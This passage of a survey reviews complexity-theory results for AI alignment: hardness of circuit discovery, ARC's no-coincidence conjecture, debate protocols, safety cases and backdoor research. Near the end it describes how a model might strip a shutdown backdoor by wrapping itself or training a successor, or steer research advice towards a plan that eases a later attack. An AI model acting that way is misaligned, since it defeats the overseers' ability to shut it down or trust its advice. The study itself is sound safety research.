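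A simple program therefore works. It starts with all features and drops one at a time as long as the average stays above the target. When it can't drop any single feature, it can't drop several together either. If the average is over a fixed set of recorded inputs, the program takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. But the same task is NP-hard for a single decision by a neural network, even with a fixed set of inputs.

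Solving the easier task can show a bank which features matter most across its customers, but not why the model rejected a particular applicant. It is also a poor way to look for backdoors, because a trigger that occurs in one application in a trillion hardly changes an average.

The other easier case concerns a special kind of network. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, explain a decision by such a model much as one would explain a linear one:

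1. For each feature, a verifier calculates how far that feature's contribution could move the total towards the opposite answer, if the feature varied within an allowed range.
2. The program sorts the features by this amount.
3. It uses repeated halving to find how many of the most important features it has to fix. At each stage the verifier checks whether the features fixed so far are enough.

With 30 features, the last step takes about five checks, even though there are about a billion possible sets. The result is the smallest sufficient reason within the allowed range. Each check is still a verification problem, which is NP-hard in general, but most checks involve only a small network with one input.

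On a breast cancer dataset, the new method found reasons with 4 features on average and took 36 seconds. The usual method, which drops features one by one, left about 16 and took over ten minutes. On one of two credit datasets, the new method took longer than the usual one but found shorter reasons.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also tried replacing each of the verifier's checks with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which took only five to seven seconds per explanation. But the verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on the other. Sampling had missed narrow ranges in which a feature's contribution changed sharply. These models are among the simplest neural networks to interpret, so the result is a reason to doubt explanations that researchers have tested only on samples.

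Additive models can't replace language models, because they can't represent how features change each other's meaning. For example, no additive model can approve exactly those applicants who have one of two yes-or-no features but not both. In a sentence, almost every word affects how to read the others.

### Finding a model circuit

Many interpretability researchers try to explain the computation itself by looking for a model circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines several versions of this search as precise problems. It covers multilayer networks and treats each neuron as a separate part. Transformers contain such networks, so the results also apply to neuron-by-neuron searches in language models.

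A model circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network with all the other neurons removed. The table lists some of the problems, where k is a limit on the number of neurons.

| Question | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient model circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
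| Can copying at most k neurons' activations from another input also reproduce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Are there at most k neurons such that every sufficient model circuit contains at least one of them? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | polynomial time | open problem |

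The last problem is easy when both sets of inputs are given, because a program only has to run the network on them and compare the activations. But a neuron that responds to pictures of dogs may have no effect on what the network does with them.

### Why small model circuits are hard to find

A reduction from the problem of finding 20 mutual acquaintances among 100 people shows where the difficulty comes from. Given a list of who knows whom, we can build this network:

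1. There is a single input, which we set to 1.
2. Each person has a neuron that copies the input, so it outputs 1.
3. Each pair of people who know each other has a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the outputs of their two neurons. It outputs 1 only if both of those neurons are present.
4. The output neuron gives 1 if at least 190 pair neurons output 1, and 0 otherwise.

We can assume at least 190 pairs know each other, since otherwise there would be no group of 20 to find. The whole network then outputs 1. Is there a sufficient model circuit with at most 212 neurons?

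If 20 people all know one another, their 20 neurons, the neurons for their 190 pairs, the input and the output form a circuit of 212 neurons that outputs 1. Conversely, any model circuit of at most 212 neurons that outputs 1 must contain the input, the output and at least 190 active pair neurons, which leaves room for at most 20 people. Twenty people form exactly 190 pairs, so all of them must know one another. Any fast program for finding small model circuits would therefore also find groups of people who all know one another.

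The network has only a few layers, one input and one output, and every connection has weight 1. So making networks shallow or restricting their weights doesn't remove the difficulty.

Looking only for small model circuits doesn't make the search easy either. Some NP-complete problems are manageable when one number k is small, because a program can solve them in time 2ᵏ × n, where n is the size of the input. With k = 20 and n = 1,000, that is about a billion steps. Trying every group of 20 among 1,000 items takes about 10⁴¹ steps, and researchers believe that every method for finding groups of acquaintances has this kind of growth as k increases. The size of the model circuit in the reduction depends only on k, so finding a small model circuit is hard in the same way. Adolfi and colleagues prove that most of the problems in the table stay hard in this sense even when the network's depth, its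 largest weight and the size of the model circuit are all small.

One exception is the question about removing neurons from a given group. If the group has 20 neurons, a program can try all roughly one million subsets, which is practical for testing whether a few suspect neurons can take over from one another.

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximate answer, under standard assumptions. No efficient program can guarantee a sufficient model circuit that is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms. Nor can an efficient program find the smallest one in all but a small number of cases. But a program that fails on only a small fraction of networks, such as one in a million, can still fail on an enormous number of them, so these results don't show that typical networks are hard.

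### What a fast program can find

Adolfi and colleagues found one version of the problem that a program can solve quickly. A quasi-minimal model circuit gives the right output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change that output. To find one, a program lists the network's neurons in any order. If they were removed one by one in that order, the network would stop giving the right output at some point before the end. The program finds a place where removing one more neuron changes the output by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons.

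The guarantee is weak because all the other neurons in the model circuit may be unnecessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. One part computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and one always gives 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts give 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂. The table shows four standards of minimality for this network.

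| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks it | All parts except the one that gives 0 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | The x₂ part and both x₁ parts |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of parts breaks it | One x₁ part and one "differ" part |
| Smallest | No other has fewer parts | The x₂ part |

The locally minimal example still contains two useless parts, but only removing both at once reveals this. The subset-minimal example has no useless parts, but it computes x₂ in a different way than the smallest example does. Five different model circuits in this tiny network are subset-minimal, so even a careful search can return just one of several correct explanations.

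### What this means for current methods

Interpretability researchers use heuristics, which are fast methods without a guarantee. One example is ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It removes one component of the network at a time and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues point out that such a method is unlikely to solve the hard problems above, because it runs in polynomial time, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal model circuits. They suggest this explains why it sometimes gives interesting results, and why its results can include superfluous parts and vary from task to task.

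The theorems require a circuit to give exactly the same output as the network, but in practice these researchers often accept one that reproduces most of the network's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues leave such approximate circuits to future work, so nobody has shown that finding them is hard in the same way.

The theorems also concern the worst case, such as a network built to encode a list of acquaintances, which is not something networks are trained to do in practice. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) suggests that trained networks may be easier to interpret because they have to perform complex tasks with a limited number of parameters and limited weights, which may favour an orderly internal structure. Researchers can also run any experiment on a network and measure every activation. According to the paper, full reverse-engineering would probably be possible but take about as much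 effort as understanding biological networks.

Redundancy might also help, because a heuristic is more likely to find a small sufficient model circuit if the network contains many of them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have this kind of structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because different heuristics often disagree and often produce unfaithful results. This evidence is not conclusive, since a poor heuristic could fail on a network that a better one would handle easily.

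The stronger objection is that nobody has bounded the heuristics' errors. Verification is also NP-complete, yet verifiers solve many practical problems, and a verifier that succeeds produces either a proof or a counterexample. A heuristic for finding model circuits, by contrast, returns a circuit without showing how much smaller the best one is or how the returned circuit behaves on untested inputs. To rely on structure in trained networks, researchers would have to define that structure precisely, prove that a method works when it is present, and check that the networks have it. They have not yet done this for large models. Whether a short explanation exists at all is a separate question.

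How much this matters depends on the use. The activation tools in the *AuditBench* tests were sometimes useful without any proof of their accuracy, because the investigator could treat their output as a lead and test it by talking to the model. An overseer who wants to conclude from a model circuit that the network contains no harmful mechanism needs much stronger evidence, because the circuit could be missing the harmful part.

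### How faithful the discovered model circuits are

Recent evidence suggests that the circuits researchers find in a model can depend heavily on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites 2025 work on EAP-IG, a method for finding circuits in transformers. The method returned markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour. If the network computes the behaviour the same way for both sets of prompts, at least one of these circuits must be incomplete or contain irrelevant parts.

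*Certified Circuits* also cites 2024 findings that common faithfulness scores change with details of the evaluation, and that an explanation can look faithful on the examples used to find it but fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues connect such failures to the difference between the two columns of their table, one for given inputs and one for all inputs. A test on a set of prompts covers only given inputs, while a claim about how the network works usually covers all inputs. For sufficient model circuits, the all-inputs version is a harder kind of problem.

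Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to close part of this gap. The verifier checks whether any input in a small region around an example can make the outputs of the whole network and the proposed model circuit differ by more than a set amount. If it proves that none can, the model circuit is faithful throughout that region, not just at the sampled points.

When researchers test a circuit, they usually replace the activations of all the neurons outside it with fixed values, such as zero or an average, and the choice of values can change the result. Hadad and colleagues therefore ask the verifier to cover every combination of values that these neurons could take for inputs in the region.

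They tested their method on image classifiers from the verification literature, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. They report that it gave much stronger guarantees than sampling-based methods, whose circuits could stop being faithful after even tiny changes to the input. The method has the same limits as the verifier, which can't yet handle a large language model.

A proof of this kind covers one fixed model circuit. It doesn't show that the search would have found the same circuit from different examples. *Certified Circuits* aims to guarantee that the discovered structure stays the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset.

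## Whether every surprising property of a network has a checkable explanation

The hardness results are about finding explanations, and they leave open whether a short explanation always exists. Eric Neyman stated this question precisely in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

He started from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but if 11% of its digits turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The reason can be either a proof or a heuristic argument, which makes a fact plausible without proving it.

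### A coincidence among reversible circuits

A reversible circuit is a Boolean circuit that never gives the same output for two different inputs. Neyman considers reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. He builds a random one by stacking n² layers. Each layer divides the bits at random into n groups of three and applies a random reversible gate to each group.

He studies a property P, which a circuit has if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If such outputs stand for catastrophic actions, a circuit with this property never takes one on an input ending in n zeros.

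Suppose n = 20. About a trillion of the 60-bit inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all 60-bit strings, each of these inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should do so. In general, the expected number is 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ.

The probability that there are none is about e^(−2ⁿ), which is roughly 10^(−455,000) for n = 20. There are fewer than 10^70,000 reversible circuits of this size, so we shouldn't expect even one to have the property by chance. But some do, such as the circuit that flips every bit and so turns the 20 final zeros into ones.

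The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that every such circuit has a reason of this kind that a program can check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

1. For every C with property P, some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

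Either condition is easy to meet alone, by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

Neyman first considered a simpler property, that a Boolean circuit outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could test that on a few random inputs, without any advice. Random testing fails for property P because only about one relevant input in 2ⁿ violates it in a typical circuit. For n = 100, finding such an input would take about 10³⁰ tries.

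### What the verifier's approval means

V may accept some circuits that don't have the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. The first n bits no longer matter, so there are only 2ⁿ cases to consider, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking the property. The expected number of cases that break it is now 1, and the circuit has the property with probability 1/e, or about 37%.

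Chance alone determines which of these circuits have the property. The advice can include the fact that the first n bits stay the same, but this is equally true of the 63% that lack the property, so V will presumably accept those too. V's acceptance therefore shows that a circuit has some structure that could explain the property, but doesn't prove that the circuit is safe.

ARC is interested in the conjecture because trained networks also have surprising properties. A model such as GPT-4 predicts its training data far better than a random network would. ARC hopes to explain this accuracy completely, in a form that a program can use to estimate the risk of rare failures. People would not have to understand the explanation, which could be very long because it would have to include much of what the model has learned, such as the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

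If the conjecture is true, every circuit with property P has an explanation of manageable length. That would support ARC's belief that networks can be explained in full, but it would not provide a way to find the explanations. If the conjecture is false, every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits also misses some circuits that have the property. Neyman writes that ARC might then change its research direction.

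In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) would take a refutation of the conjecture as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. But a few extremely rare circuits would be enough to refute the conjecture, and training might never produce anything like them.

### Why it is hard to prove or refute

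Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. To see this, take any Boolean circuit F with n input bits and build a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, that changes nothing if F(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if F(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when F(x) = 1. So the new circuit has property P exactly when F never outputs 1, which is coNP-complete to decide.

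If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists consider false and ARC doesn't believe either. Allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes the task much easier, because V can accept any circuit that the advice shows to have a feature almost no random circuit has, such as far too many gates of one kind.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% could be raised to any fixed percentage below 100%, though V might then need far more time. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that he didn't see why the assumption should be true.

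The same post points out that the conjecture follows from NP = coNP. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A refutation based on an unproven cryptographic assumption would avoid the need for such a proof and still be informative.

Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. AISI still lists proving it as an open problem. Neyman thinks finding a particular verifier that seems to work is a more realistic goal.

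### Evidence and objections

ARC proved a similar principle for a simpler problem, counting triangles in a random network. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability 1%. The expected number of triangles is a million, so a network with well over ten million would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. For large enough networks, a verifier given short advice can recognise every such case in time proportional to the number of connections, while accepting almost no random network. ARC concluded that this problem was too simple to be a good test.

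Neyman also reports experiments with small reversible circuits chosen at random from those with property P. In each case, the reason the circuit had P was obvious from looking at it. This is weak evidence about large circuits, which have room for much more complicated reasons.

In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one critic argued that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. Hilton replied that the principle doesn't cover ordinary luck. For example, ten bits can encode about 1,000 statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no particular reason. Property P, however, is so improbable that luck shouldn't produce it in any circuit.

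This answers only part of the objection. The improbability is good evidence that something other than luck explains the property, but that explanation could still be too long to write down or too hard to check.

Obfuscation seems to offer a way to construct such a case. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore obfuscating reversible circuits by making many small random changes that preserve what the circuit computes. Suppose someone does this to the circuit that flips every bit, until no efficient test can distinguish the result from a random circuit. V could then no longer recognise the property from the circuit alone.

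But the advice can list the changes, so V can undo them one at a time to recover the original circuit and check why it has the property. The scrambled circuit is therefore not a counterexample, although someone who has only that circuit may have no practical way to find the advice. A counterexample would need to have the property without any short explanation, and an account of how someone made the circuit counts as an explanation.

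Such a counterexample would be hard to present, because showing that a family of circuits all have property P would require a proof, and V could accept that proof as advice. Neyman points out that this rules out only refutations that exhibit particular circuits. One could still prove that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

### A version for neural networks

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a version of the question for neural networks in *Theory and AI Alignment*. The network takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers. The surprising property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. In a network with random weights, each output is negative half the time, so about 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ inputs should make them all negative.

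This estimate of the coincidence assumes that the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, which is false for many random networks. Dunbar and Aaronson calculated how the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer in very wide networks. With ReLU units, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. A deep network of this kind gives nearly the same output for every input.

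This happens because a ReLU's output is never negative, so its average is above zero and every input receives the same upward push. Subtracting that average, about 0.4, from each unit's output removes the problem. Using an approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation fades to zero if and only if the unit's function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

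The conjecture in their paper needs a small correction. It concerns networks with only 2ⁿ possible inputs and n outputs, so the expected number of all-negative outputs for a random network is 1. If the outputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have the property by chance, so no verifier can accept all of these and also reject 99% of random networks. Aaronson's version, which uses 2n input bits, avoids this problem.

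Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. In the talk, Aaronson says he is sceptical. He suspects that a network with the property would by default have it for an "inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still relied on the principle in 2026, but its post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding explanatory structure and using it. The post calls good toy examples a priority and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". It also accepts that obfuscation could defeat any method that examines only the finished weights, so ARC plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

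### Whether a short record of training is enough

A complete record of training may be far larger than the model. Aaronson asks, in a question he learned from Neyman, whether a short digest of the record would be just as useful. In the abstract version of the question, a string x of m bits represents the training data and all the random choices made during training. An efficiently computable function f turns x into the trained model f(x), which has only n bits, and m might be as large as n².

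Some properties, such as whether the model contains a cryptographic backdoor, depend only on the model but may be easy to compute only for someone who has x. The question is whether x always has an efficiently computable digest g(x), of length proportional to n, from which all such properties are easy to compute.

Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. N is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The "model" is bˣ modulo N for a suitable number b, and its properties are the values of cˣ modulo N for other numbers c.

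For example, let p = 3, q = 11 and b = 2, so N = 33, and let x = 1,234,567. Powers modulo 33 repeat every (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20 steps, and x has remainder 7 when divided by 20, so 7 can replace x as the exponent. The model is then 2⁷ = 128, which is 29 modulo 33. If c = 5, the property is 5⁷ = 78,125, which is 14 modulo 33.

With 1,000-bit primes, x has a million bits, while the model and the digest have about 2,000 each. Repeated squaring computes cˣ quickly from x, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the exponent from the model alone. The digest would solve this problem, but computing it seems to require (p − 1)(q − 1), which would reveal the secret primes. In the small example, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20, so the primes add up to 33 + 1 − 20 = 14, and 3 and 11 are the only two numbers with that sum and a product of 33.

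So a short digest exists, but the trainer apparently can't compute it. Aaronson has not ruled out that another digest would work, and a large quantum computer could factor N. The function is also very different from ordinary training. At most, the example would show that a short digest isn't always available, which leaves open whether one is available for language models.

Other candidates also have weaknesses. One of Aaronson's students suggested generating x from a short secret seed, which would serve as the digest, but x would then no longer be a uniformly random string. The cryptographer Geoffroy Couteau proposed a construction meant to resist quantum computers, using encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The construction requires someone to choose a secret key and hide it from the trainer. Aaronson objected that it is hard to see what this would correspond to in machine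 learning, where the training process should have access to its own history.

A short digest may also be too slow to use. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The training program and a random seed determine the whole network, so together they are a very short description of it. But using this description could require repeating the training. ARC suggests that useful advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

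The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling* proposes a related hypothesis, that a second algorithm can run alongside training, see the same random choices and build an explanation of the model. The explanation should let a program estimate the model's average output at least as accurately as testing random inputs would with the same amount of computation. This is less demanding than the digest problem, because the explanation only has to help with averages, not with every property that the full record makes easy to compute. If producing the explanation took as much computation as training, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

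## How these arguments changed what alignment researchers work on

Some of these results clearly changed what researchers did next. In other cases, new work came after a result, but the researchers gave other reasons for doing it.

### After obfuscated arguments

Obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw, led directly to new debate protocols, including prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with them. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI cites obfuscated arguments as a reason to expect that debate training won't produce honest systems, and their discovery as an example of what experiments can contribute.

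The debate results have a weaker link to a proposal called imitative generalisation. Barnes described it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), soon after those results, and it came from her work with Christiano at OpenAI. But the reason she gives for it is unrelated to hidden flaws in arguments. People can train a model only on questions they can answer, so on other questions the model may learn to say what a person would say, even when it could give a more accurate answer.

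In her example, someone has labelled photos of dogs by breed, and every husky in them happens to be standing on snow. A network trained on these photos may learn to recognise snow and then fail on huskies standing on grass. Imitative generalisation instead searches for written instructions z with the highest score:

log P(z) + the sum of log P(label | photo, z) over all labelled photos

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions, and the second measures how well people could predict the known labels by following them. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels at the bottom" fit the labelled photos equally well. If people find the first 1,000 times more plausible, its score is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label new photos, and a model learns to imitate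 their labelling.

Instructions containing everything a large model knows could be far too long to read, so Barnes suggests using debate to help people find the relevant parts. The proposal still relies on debate, and obfuscated arguments could presumably cause problems there too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI in 2021, took up the closely related problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe. ARC's report includes a counterexample to debate, but Barnes had already described the underlying problem, which would exist even if debaters could find every flaw.

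### Looking for the worst case

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano explains how he chooses what to work on. He wants a way to stop AI systems from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, whatever kind of model training turns out to produce. He works in a loop:

1. Propose a training method.
2. Describe a way it could fail. The story may be unlikely, but it must not contradict anything known.
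3. Change the method to rule out failures of that kind, or start again.

A programmer might write a rule for rewarding an AI system, but the system could exploit a loophole in the rule. If people rate the system's behaviour instead, it might do harmful things that they can't recognise as harmful. Debate is one proposal for solving this problem, and obfuscated arguments are one way debate could fail.

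A method that survived this process wouldn't depend on what networks learn or how that changes as they grow, which nobody can reliably predict. The process is also quick, because a thought experiment can rule out a proposal before anyone trains a model. Christiano compares this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually turned them into precise definitions. He would still test any method that survived, and he expects applying such methods to take far more work than the theory.

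In the discussion of the post, Christiano came close to denying that the trouble with debate had sent him back to theory. He said he had paused his theoretical work to help get applied research going, and that his return to it was not due to a new belief that the algorithms weren't ready. His earlier proposal was iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help train better assistants, and he added that he could always think of ways it might fail.

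Some readers doubted that there has to be a method that works in the worst case. One objected that deception is the default result of optimising hard for almost any goal, so calling it a strange failure that developers should be able to avoid is misleading. Christiano replied that insecure software is also the default in some sense, yet it results from avoidable design mistakes. His reply expresses an intuition and doesn't show that a solution exists. He also said he wouldn't expect to be able to design a bridge that stays up in the worst case.

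Another reader thought the comparison with cryptography should make Christiano more pessimistic, since a security proof can rest on the wrong definitions or assumptions. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe the attacks a proof leaves out, and that people often don't prioritize preventing them.

The method may also be too strict. Christiano treats a story about failure as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, so he may reject proposals that would work well on real networks. One response to the debate results was that OpenAI's team expected too much. Even a cooperative human expert can't put everything they know into words, so a method that reveals part of what an AI system knows would still be useful, especially if the judge only needs to notice catastrophes. This is a fair point about usefulness, but a judge who faces an argument with a hidden flaw can't tell whether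 the question is one that debate handles well.

### Turning a safety case into research problems

Theory has shaped a research programme most clearly at AISI. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the alignment team there starts with the claim that a system is safe to use, works out what would have to be true for this to hold, and turns each gap into a separate problem. The team then tries to fund many attempts at each problem.

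AISI's stated reason is that researchers find it hard to see which problems matter most, so they neglect some in favour of ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. It also wanted to recruit experts who had never worked on alignment, such as complexity theorists, who can work on a well-defined problem without knowing the whole safety case. The team chose to look for theorems about what training achieves with enough data, time and computing power. It thought that experiments on current models were too weak as evidence and that full formal verification was probably too hard.

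The table gives some of the problems that came out of the debate safety case.

| Gap in the safety case | Problem for theorists |
|---|---|
| Most real arguments have at least one unstable step | Show that avoiding deliberate mistakes requires less stability than avoiding accidental ones |
| People misjudge some questions, and nobody knows which | Design a debate that reports uncertainty if errors on a small share of questions could reverse the answer |
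| A debater may hold back its best arguments | Find a protocol that prevents this, perhaps by letting debaters extend answers that are correct but incomplete |
| Many answers are acceptable, so a model can choose among them for its own purposes | Make the model's choice random with respect to any such purpose |

Irving's example of the second gap is that many organisations plan to use AI systems for safety research, and people like to believe that a new safety method will work.

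The last gap concerns tasks such as giving research advice. Suppose 1,000 research plans are good enough, but one of them would make a later attack easier. A model could recommend that plan every time and still pass review. One idea is to leave the model less choice, but the restriction would have to apply to the plan's content rather than its wording. For example, if a hash of the answer had to end in ten zero bits, which happens for only about one text in 1,024, the model could keep rewording that plan until a version passed, which would take about 1,000 attempts.

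Working through the safety case also changed the team's priorities. A commenter doubted that debate would succeed but thought many of the problems were useful anyway. An AISI researcher replied that the exercise had made exploration hacking, the third gap in the table, seem like a larger part of the alignment problem than before.

AISI set up the Alignment Project to fund such work. The project started in 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and one of its research areas is computational complexity theory. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a further $7.5 million, and members of the AISI team later described the project as a £30 million fund. These totals cover all research areas. They show that funders wanted outside experts to work on alignment, but not how many complexity theorists took up the problems or solved any.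 AISI thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment in 2025.

### Choosing which theorems to build on

Complexity theory has many results about checking a powerful prover, and the AISI team's relativisation test is a way to choose among them. Aaronson recalls that when OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team was most excited about these results. The team wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could show how a weak verifier might force a powerful AI system to tell the truth.

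A proof passes the test if it still works when human judgment is treated as a black box. Shamir's proof of IP = PSPACE fails because it would require asking people about inputs that mean nothing to them. Debate and cross-examination pass because they don't require this. But the test only narrows the choice, since the original debate protocol passes it and still fails on obfuscated arguments.

Aaronson has a more basic doubt, which is that theorems like IP = PSPACE apply only to statements already in mathematical form. He asks how anyone could formalize "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suspects that doing so is most of the problem. A human oracle helps a little, because nobody then has to define a fair clause mathematically, but someone still has to decide which questions to ask and how the answers bear on whether the system is safe.

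### From finding backdoors to living with them

The 2022 theorems about undetectable backdoors also led Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues to look in 2024 for ways to remove a backdoor's effect without finding it. The Alignment Project notes that detecting a backdoor before the trigger arrives might be impossible, and asks for ways to "detect or mitigate" backdoors. One of its open problems is to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

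This was only a partial change of direction. Goldwasser and colleagues had already analysed one form of mitigation, adding noise to inputs, in the 2022 paper. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game still tries to detect the trigger when it arrives. Researchers also kept building tools to find hidden behaviours, as *AuditBench* shows. The theorems give them little reason to stop, because the behaviours these researchers study don't have cryptographic protection.

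Aaronson is interested in backdoors that developers might plant for safety. A model could contain a secret phrase that shuts it down, hidden so well that the model couldn't find it by examining its own weights. Even without finding the backdoor, the model might be able to get rid of it. For example, it could run inside another program that replaces any shutdown command it outputs, or train a successor without the backdoor. Aaronson therefore asks how to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up abilities that are useful to it. The Alignment Project also asks whether backdoors could serve as a security measure.

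### More theorists and more money

After two years at OpenAI, Aaronson used a three-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to build a group at the University of Texas at Austin. He wants it to work like a consulting shop that solves theoretical problems for alignment researchers. In 2025 he said he still had no systematic account of what theorists can contribute, only a collection of separate problems.

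Aaronson's best-known contribution, a way to watermark text written by a language model, influenced a product. A language model normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Aaronson proposed making these choices with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The text is just as good, but someone with the key can detect a statistical pattern that shows which model wrote it. OpenAI never used this watermark, partly because it feared losing customers, but Google DeepMind adopted a very similar method for its Gemini models. Translating the text into another language and back can remove the watermark.

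In June 2026, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced a much larger organisation in *Sequent*. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Two weeks later, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the organisation would be called Resolution because a formal verification company was already using the name Sequent.

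Resolution gives several reasons for starting a new organisation. It believes that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to show in advance that it will be safe. It wants AI systems to do much of the research and expects theory to help people tell real progress from apparent progress. It also wants to be free to raise the alarm if it finds only obstacles. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this independence in *Import AI 461* (Clark 2026).

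In July, Resolution received the largest AI safety grant that Coefficient Giving had ever made. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the base grant at $108 million, with another $52 million depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution had nearly 30 staff by August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, and aims for 40 to 80 within two years.

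Resolution's programme covers learning theory, game theory and experiments as well as complexity theory, so the grant doesn't show how much complexity theory has achieved. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains its faster spending mainly by the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon and that new donors will enter the field. Its grantmakers also recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research, known for its experimental work. But Coefficient Giving does want more theorists involved, and gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

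### Where theory has changed little

AI companies still develop their safety methods mostly by experiment. In 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* called aligning superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem." Aaronson says recent progress in alignment, including interpretability, has come almost entirely from trying things and seeing what works. Resolution itself says that no theoretical non-profit has yet affected how developers train the largest models.

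Google DeepMind is a partial exception. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Brown-Cohen, who proved several of the theorems about debate, among the company's safety researchers. He has also written about its debate training experiments, but these used competition mathematics and don't show that Google trains its products with debate.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* illustrates the experimental approach. The company's model, Claude, searched for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. On deception in a small model, it closed 85% of the gap on average. Six experienced researchers averaged 20%, though they couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results. Claude's results didn't require a theorem, but the scores don't show in which new situations the fixes would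 fail.

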